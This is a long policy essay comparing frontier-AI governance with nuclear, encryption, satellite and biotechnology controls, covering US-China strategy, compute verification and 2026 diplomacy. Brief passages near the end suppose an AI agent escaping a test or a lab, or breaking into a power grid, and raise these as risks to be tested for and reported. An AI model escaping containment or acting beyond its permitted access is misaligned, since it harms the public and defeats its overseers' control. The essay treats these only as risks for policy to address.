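The episode is also evidence against a strategy of winning a race first and setting the terms afterwards. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, but it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where Soviet atomic facilities were. It could neither persuade the Soviet Union to stop developing a bomb nor be confident of stopping it by force. The US lead in AI is much shorter, usually a matter of months.

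### Why the 1963 test ban succeeded

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals, and their tests were spreading radioactive fallout over populated areas far from the test sites. Walker and Wellock write that the fallout turned radiation from a specialist concern into front-page news. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

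The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect these tests from outside the other's territory. The United States had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 from radioactive dust collected by aircraft. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

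The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty benefited both the United States and the Soviet Union. It reduced fallout and made it harder for new countries to develop a bomb, and neither superpower gave up much military strength, since both could keep testing underground. The arms race continued, and both tested underground for more than 25 years. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

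The balance of power had also changed since 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Hatz cites a similar explanation for the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, namely that it became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments first, then subsidised companies | Mostly private companies |
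| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips, though anyone can copy a finished model |
| What outsiders can see | Explosions above ground | Data centres and released models, but not training or internal use |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima for bombs, mostly theory for early reactors | Real cyberattacks, but disputed evidence on loss of control |
| Commercial value | Uncertain for years | Already very large |

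In 1946 Truman could have offered to stop making bombs because his government owned the whole programme. A president who wanted to stop AI training would need legal power over private companies. The reactor programme after 1954, which involved private companies, is therefore a closer match for AI, but the government owned the reactors' fuel, which gave the Atomic Energy Commission an advantage that AI regulators lack.

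**Scarce materials.** *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on materials found in only some parts of the world. Chips are scarce too, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does nothing about model weights that are already public. Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, misjudged even the Soviet Union's uranium supply, believing it lacked the high-grade ore needed to build a bomb quickly. Officials who rely on chip controls could make a similar mistake about China.

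Training an AI model resembles an underground nuclear test more than an atmospheric one, because it is hard to verify from a distance. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they cannot tell from its power use whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. A treaty on training would probably need inspections or chip monitoring. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests.

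Even the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not produce an agreement on nuclear control, so an AI disaster might not produce one either. Early reactor regulators faced a problem closer to today's, because they had to judge the risk of accidents that had never happened. A major 1975 study concluded that the risks were very small, but the NRC withdrew its full support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, whether high or low, deserve similar caution.

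In 1955 Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". His worry was reasonable because utilities expected no quick profits and the government had to coax them into building reactors. Frontier AI companies don't need to be coaxed, so the AEC's best excuse for putting growth first does not apply to them.

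Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. International ownership of a scarce material is probably one such policy. The case for a separate regulator applies to AI much better, because it depends on officials' responsibilities and not on how the technology works. CAISI has a milder version of the AEC's conflict, since it tests American models and also has to defend their makers against foreign rules. But a new regulator limited to commercial AI would leave the same kind of gap that Congress left in 1974, when it excluded the government's own weapons plants from the NRC's authority.

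## What do encryption, satellites and biotechnology show?

Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, but companies and universities developed much of modern encryption, commercial satellites and genetic engineering. The US government tried to restrain all three, with very different results.

### Weak encryption for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 20th century, governments had the best methods almost to themselves. Then, in 1976, two researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key, and companies later built encryption into ordinary software. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, explain how the US government tried to slow its spread. It classed encryption products as munitions and in the early 1990s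 refused most requests to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. Officials wanted to go on reading foreign messages. (Kehl and her co-authors worked for a group that campaigns for strong encryption.)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The rule was clear because key length was easy to measure, but a fixed limit became outdated as computers got faster. By the late 1990s, researchers had publicly shown that export-grade encryption was easy to break.

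The limit also affected Americans. Large companies such as Microsoft could make a strong version for the US market and a weak one for export. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too.

In April 1993 the White House proposed a different way to keep access. The Clipper chip would give telephones a strong cipher chosen by the NSA, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key. The Treasury would keep one half of each key and NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, the other. They would release both halves to police with legal authorisation. The scheme was voluntary, though the government planned to buy so many of the devices that the chip would become the standard.

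Only two of the 320 public comments that NIST received were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the strong encryption. Officials then offered companies looser export limits if they arranged for outside parties to hold the keys, but dropped that idea too. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warning that the policy would hold back the global growth of American technology companies was decisive. AI companies now make a similar argument against safety rules. On encryption, the companies' commercial interest largely matched the public's interest in security, because strong encryption also protects people from criminals.

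### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of the limits

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated putting source code online as an export, so he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violates the First Amendment. Oddly, the rules also depended on the medium. The State Department had told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a printed book containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code.

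In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. It later withdrew the decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The case therefore left no binding appeals court ruling, though people often cite it as having settled that the government can't license code. The dispute over the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models could also end without a binding ruling, since Commerce lifted them before a court had ruled.

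The government loosened its export controls in steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In 1998 Commerce let companies export 56-bit products without a licence, and in January 2000 it removed nearly all limits on retail products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

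Foreign encryption products had made the limits harder to defend. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The paper also cites a government advisory panel's example of Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than American browsers offered and won half of Europe's internet banking market.

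Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that wanted looser rules, helped pay for this survey, which counted products, not sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised. Even so, by 1999 anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it. The limits probably did more to keep it out of ordinary software than to keep it from those people. That may have been valuable to the NSA, but there is no public record of what the agency learned as a result.

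### How a dead rule caused a live flaw

In March 2015, fifteen years after the export limits ended, researchers announced FREAK, an attack on web browsers. The limits had restricted RSA keys, which need to be much longer than other keys to give the same protection, to 512 bits. Many web servers could still supply these weak keys for old foreign browsers.

The attack began when a browser asked a server for strong encryption. An attacker controlling the network between them changed the request to one for the export version, and the server sent back a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected a weak key it hadn't requested, but the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some software accepted it anyway. The attacker could then break the key within hours and read passwords or other private data.

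Engineers had thought the old export-grade encryption mode was harmless. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), they believed that almost no servers still offered it and that breaking a new key for every connection would be too much trouble. In fact, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted it. Many also reused one weak key for as long as they were running, so breaking that key once exposed many connections.

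Kehl and colleagues call the flaw a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export versions. Programmers also contributed by failing to remove the old mode and by writing browsers that wrongly accepted it, but the weak mode would not have existed without the rule. Making developers build a deliberately weaker version of a product may leave this kind of flaw behind, a risk that making them delay a product does not carry.

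Encryption is an imperfect guide to frontier AI because one skilled person can write a strong encryption program, while building a frontier model takes billions of dollars and many chips. The comparison is closer for open-weight models.

### Satellites become munitions

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites failed. Engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports allegations that their advice could make Chinese missiles more accurate and reliable. It adds that at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security.

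Congress responded in 1998 with the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act (Public Law 105-261). One section dealt specifically with the problem by requiring Americans to get a State Department licence before helping to investigate a failed foreign launch, and Defense Department officials to monitor the work. But another section moved all commercial satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, along with related items such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. This change applied to sales to allies as well as to China. The law also took away the president's power to move satellites off the list, although the president kept that power for other dual-use goods.

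By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State wanted the rule changed. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that ordinary communications satellites were available from foreign suppliers and that treating them as munitions provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". They still wanted some controls, because a country with little experience in space could use such satellites for basic military communications.

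They also found that the law directed money to the wrong risks. Companies had to pay for guards in Russia to watch a table made to hold a satellite, even after the satellite was no longer on it. Yet the law did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

### Did the law cost American companies their market?

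The usual evidence is a fall in market share. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), American companies earned 63% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 1996–1998 and 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review, using a different measure, reports a fall from 83% to 50% but attributes only part of it to export rules.

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that these comparisons are misleading. (ITAR is the set of regulations covering items on the munitions list.) The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the customer ordered it. Much of the revenue from 1996–1998 therefore came from orders placed in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the munitions list. The later fall also coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, and American satellite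 companies such as Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt around that time. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, with the strict rules still in force.

This is a convincing case against blaming the law for the whole decline. The law may still have reduced American sales, since the American share might have recovered faster without it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, organisations estimated that export controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. They had an interest in giving high figures, but they also described specific losses, including cases where foreign buyers asked them to leave controlled parts out of their bids.

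From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, built without controlled American parts so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. The best-selling model turned out to contain such parts, which suppliers had shipped without the required licences. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the business, had dropped the line by 2013. European manufacturers could build satellites but apparently found it hard to avoid using American components.

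In January 2013 President Obama signed a defence authorisation act that repealed the 1999 rule, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. Most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce list in 2014. But the government kept the ban on selling them to China, and Hoffner thinks this made the change politically possible. He also says researchers still need to work out how much the ban slowed China's space programme.

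Satellites are more like AI chips than AI models, because they are physical goods with specialised parts that rivals struggle to replace. The satellite case is good evidence against broad export controls that also cover allies, but much weaker evidence about narrow controls aimed at China.

### Biologists accept limits

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

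The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment and, for riskier work, required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but most said they would follow them. As experiments produced little evidence of the feared dangers, NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, beginning in late 1978.

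The rules did slow some American scientists. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England. A rival team at the California company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre used chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines restricted less. Genentech's team succeeded first, and American regulators approved its insulin in 1982. American companies later led the new industry.

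The guidelines clearly did not prevent this success. That does not show that restraint caused it, because the United States also had generous research funding and many investors willing to take risks. The guidelines may have helped by reassuring the public, since members of Congress had proposed stricter laws and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT.

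Few of the biologists at Asilomar had a product to sell, and most depended on public grants. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions from the technology they would be restraining, and no public funder can make them comply by withholding a grant.

### A treaty without inspections

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, banning countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in 1972, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

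The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which supposedly made drugs and vaccines for civilian use and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible, and his team could establish the real cause only after it was allowed to investigate there in the 1990s. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected in 1989.

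The treaty's failure to restrain the Soviet Union does not show that the United States was wrong to restrain itself. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. American restraint therefore did not depend on Soviet honesty, and the known victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens.

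Inspections might not have caught the cheating either, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, saying that it would not catch violators and would put American companies' secrets at risk. An inspector in an AI data centre would similarly struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

### Why the results differed

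| | Could rivals find a substitute? | Was the rule specific and easy to revise? | Could anyone check compliance? | Did compliance serve developers' interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption limits | Yes, from many countries | Yes, and the president could change it | For products on sale, but not for copies online | No |
| Satellite law | Partly, since Europe still used American parts | No, and only Congress could undo it | Mostly, though some parts slipped through | No |
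| NIH guidelines | Yes, but the aim was to prevent accidents | Yes, and NIH revised it repeatedly | Mostly, through grants and local committees | Yes, because an accident could have brought stricter laws |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, the Soviet Union could make its own weapons | No, it was a broad ban that was hard to amend | No | Not for Soviet weapons scientists |

Foreign substitutes weaken a domestic safety rule much less than an attempt to keep a technology from foreigners. Foreign encryption defeated much of the purpose of the limits on encryption exports. The June 2026 controls had the same weakness, because a Chinese model that stayed available could do what had worried officials. The NIH guidelines, however, reduced the chance of an accident in an American laboratory even if laboratories abroad were careless.

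Mistakes in a rule last longer when the rule is harder to revise. The Clinton administration dismantled most of the encryption limits in a little over three years, while Congress took 14 years to undo the satellite law. An AI law that fixed its computing threshold in the statute would risk a similar delay to the satellite law's, which letting a regulator update the threshold would avoid.

Advocates tend to choose the case that suits them. Opponents of controls on AI can cite encryption and satellites, where the government hurt American companies for a doubtful gain in security. People who doubt that China would keep a promise can cite Biopreparat. Those who want developers to hold back prefer Asilomar. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned about dangerous AI, held a conference there that produced 23 principles for AI, but no body like NIH could withhold grants from anyone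 who ignored them.

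## Can a government restrain its own companies if its rival does not?

A government has to decide what to ask of its AI companies before it knows whether a rival will ask the same of its own. Writers on AI policy give four main answers. The government can restrain its companies alone, build a bigger lead first, wait for an agreement that both sides can check, or threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects.

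### Acting alone

Abiri makes the fullest case for restraint regardless of what a rival does. The country that builds an unsafe AI system is likely to be harmed first, because its own companies, hospitals and armed forces use it. A rival's carelessness does not make that system any safer.

Suppose the American and Chinese programmes each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hurt both countries, and that safety rules would halve the risk from any programme that adopts them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% without rules, 14.5% if only the United States has them, and just under 10% if both countries do. American rules alone therefore provide roughly half the benefit of rules in both countries. That benefit disappears if American restraint leads China to take bigger risks that raise its own chance of causing a catastrophe to almost 15%.

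Restraint by the leading country could prompt its rival to take more risks, since some race models predict that a follower will gamble once winning comes within reach. This response is quite plausible if the leader halts training for a year, but hard to believe if a testing rule delays the leader by a few days. Abiri's argument is therefore much stronger for rules that cause short delays than for rules that cause long ones.

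### Building a lead first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) recommends extending the American lead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could have models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and blocked distillation. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects the talks to work best when the United States is far ahead.

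Its best argument is that companies with a rival just behind them may release models before testing them properly, and governments may be afraid to regulate. Anthropic also gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

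The plan makes the world safer only if the leader eventually spends some of its lead on safety, and the paper's recommendations are all about gaining and keeping the lead. Anthropic does not say how many months would be enough, or what the United States should then offer China. A country that is 12 months ahead can always find reasons to want 18. Nor does a big lead guarantee good terms, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed when only the United States had the bomb. (Amodei's later proposal for waiting periods at home partly answers the first objection.)

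The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's views to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. This seems too harsh, since Anthropic does answer the objection that chip shortages make Chinese engineers more inventive. It points out that developers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But Anthropic is selective about whom it believes. It treats Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as evidence that export controls work, while suggesting that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. Executives who want Beijing's help in getting chips may exaggerate too. Anthropic would also gain commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.

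### Waiting for an agreement

Others would limit training only if rivals accept the same limit and let outsiders check it. "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty on these terms. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

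A shared limit would leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged, so neither would have to give up its position for safety. It would also slow dangerous work in China, which no American law can do. Scher and his co-authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that new ways of developing AI could make the limits less effective.

A government that restrains its companies only if its rival does the same needs a way to verify that the rival is complying. If it demands reciprocity for every rule, then while it waits it will also go without rules that would put its own companies at little disadvantage.

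### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival was about to gain dominance through AI could spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain dominance. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, and is not calling for attacks.

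MAIM has an advantage over the other approaches because it does not require rivals to trust each other. It would also give a government a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, since a project that frightened the rival could provoke an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive Chinese or American advantage seemed close. But it raises serious objections. Sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it permanently, and it could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

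Jason Ross Arnold adds in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) that intelligence agencies might overlook a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. This is probably the most damaging objection to MAIM. Under nuclear deterrence a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it would have to strike first based on its judgement of someone else's software, so a false alarm could start a war.

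### What inspectors would have to find

A treaty and a threat of sabotage both require each country to know what the other is training. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find every large group of chips, tell whether it is training a model or serving customers, and measure how much computing power each training run uses.

In "Verification Methods for International AI Agreements" (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues review ten methods. Some work without the other country's permission, while others need access to its sites or changes to its chips. The main ones compare as follows.

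| Method | Does it work today? | What it shows | What it reveals to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, without permission | Big sites and their approximate power | Little that a rival's satellites can't already see |
| Power monitoring | Roughly from outside, better with meters on site | How busy a site is, and sometimes whether it seems to be training | Capacity and working patterns |
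| Chip registry | Partly, for new chips from known factories | Who owns how many chips | A country's total computing power and its shortages |
| Location checks on chips | Yes for some chips, if owners cooperate | Whether a chip has moved | Where the computing power is |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes, if the host agrees | Numbers of chips and how they are connected | Layout, suppliers and weak points |
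| Checks on training workloads | Mostly at the research stage | The size of a run and whether the developer described it honestly | Possibly weights, data and methods |

Satellites can show the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Power use can help distinguish training from serving customers. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step and often pause together to exchange results, so their power use drops at the same moments, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand during the day. An operator could disguise a training run by running other work at the same time.

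A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. This would be practical for new chips because few factories make advanced ones, provided China also reported what its own factories produce. Location checks could help keep the registry accurate. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than about 150 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. But China would have good reason to distrust American tracking on chips it depends on. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the company's H20 chip.

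Chips that are already hidden are a harder problem. An H100 can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. So 10,000 of them, using some 15 megawatts, could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month. That many chips is about 1.5% of the median estimate of the number smuggled into China, and that much power is about 1.5% of the New Carlisle site's. Satellites and a registry would probably expose a training run at today's frontier, which needs far more chips. But they could easily miss a run the size of those behind the best models of 2023, and developers keep getting more capability from smaller runs.

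Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and examine the cables. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, while a much smaller group is enough to answer customers' questions. An agreement could therefore allow only slow connections between small groups of chips, and inspectors could check this limit without seeing any software. The host would still show a rival where its computing power is and how to damage it. Soviet leaders faced the same problem with nuclear inspections in 1946, and the threat of sabotage would make it worse for data centres.

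"What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training itself. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights. The developer later gives a record of the training run to inspectors, who repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches and check whether the results match the fingerprints. Repeating a small sample takes little computing power, and a developer that invented part of the record would risk being caught.

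Repeating the calculation is difficult because someone has to handle the weights and data. The two countries could use a sealed computer that both have examined and that reports only whether the results match. They would also need chips that keep reliable records and a way to account for the slightly different results that different machines often give for the same calculation. These methods are reasonable to research, but they are not ready to support a treaty.

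None of these methods would reveal much about AI that does research. A data centre running thousands of AI systems that do research looks very much like one serving customers, so a limit on automated AI research would depend heavily on inspectors or informants inside the companies. Similarly, Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from a defector.

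### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required them to give up little, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. They did not agree on any inspections.

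Officials met again in September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term.

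The incident channel's terms are still vague. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

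If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation, but Washington can't explain an accident it hasn't heard about. California gives companies up to 15 days to report most critical incidents, which is far too long for this purpose.

Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges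 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. However, Bessent did not define "major", and a rival can't see from outside whether a person approved a strike. He said competition would not affect the agreement, but he also said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

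The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted by Stan, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Direct talks are therefore the most likely to produce early results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. However, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations.

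### Three initiatives in November

Other governments and the UN did not wait for the United States and China. AI firms signed Macron's Paris Call, though a safety group said it was too weak ("AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth," The Next Web, November 2026). The UN Secretary-General called for the world to agree on AI oversight within a year ("UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year," Al Jazeera, November 2026). The British plan centers on human control of AI ("UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center," EconoTimes, 2026).

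| | Paris Call | UN Secretary-General's call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 9 | November 23 | Proposed November 30, for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Members | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | None yet, though it is addressed to all countries | None yet, though the G20 includes the United States and China |
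| Obligations | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |
| Enforcement | None, and no deadlines | Calls for independent oversight, still to be designed | Undecided |

The Paris Call is the only one of the three with signatories, but it commits them to little. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed the EU's code of practice, which sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents and is backed by law. The Call's most useful addition is probably the promise to share alerts, because a weakness in one company's model may also exist in another's.

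The framework António Guterres has called for would have the widest possible membership and suit China's preference for the UN. But Kratsios objects to global governance, and a framework without the United States would leave out most of the world's frontier developers.

Britain's proposed compact has the advantage of going through the G20, where the United States and China are both members. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it the day after AISI's leaders warned him that nobody has a reliable way to make models behave as their developers intend. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Burnham would have a better chance of securing a narrow agreement on incident reports, which Washington and Beijing have already accepted in principle, than all four parts of the compact.

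### What a country can do without its rival

Some safety measures, most clearly protecting model weights, become more valuable when a rival refuses to cooperate. Stronger security may inconvenience researchers, but it protects both the public and the country's lead over its rival. Giving defenders early access to models also helps, whatever China does.

Incident reporting benefits a country even if its rival does not do it, because the same failure can happen in several domestic companies. Officials who learn how one AI agent escaped from a test can warn other developers within hours. If the rival also reports its incidents, both sides learn more and are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Governments can disclose that a model escaped without sharing the attack code it used.

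Testing for loss of control should cover models that companies use only internally, because a system that escapes from a laboratory in California will probably do its first damage in the United States. The tests are still unreliable, so a good result offers little reassurance, but a bad result is useful even if China never runs the same test.

An American ban on publishing model weights would give defenders some extra time, but a Chinese developer may publish a similar model a few months later, and only an agreement with China could prevent that.

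Long limits on training, or on AI that does AI research, depend most on rivals adopting similar limits. A country that is months ahead could pause once, briefly, to deal with an alarming test result without losing its lead, but repeated pauses or a year-long stop would use it up. It would do better to pause when there is clear evidence of danger than on a fixed schedule.

Congress could treat these measures differently in one law, requiring security, incident reports and testing immediately, but authorising longer limits on training that begin only when China accepts equivalent limits and inspectors can check them. American negotiators could then also tell Beijing exactly what the United States would do in return. China's planned AI law could include a similar condition.
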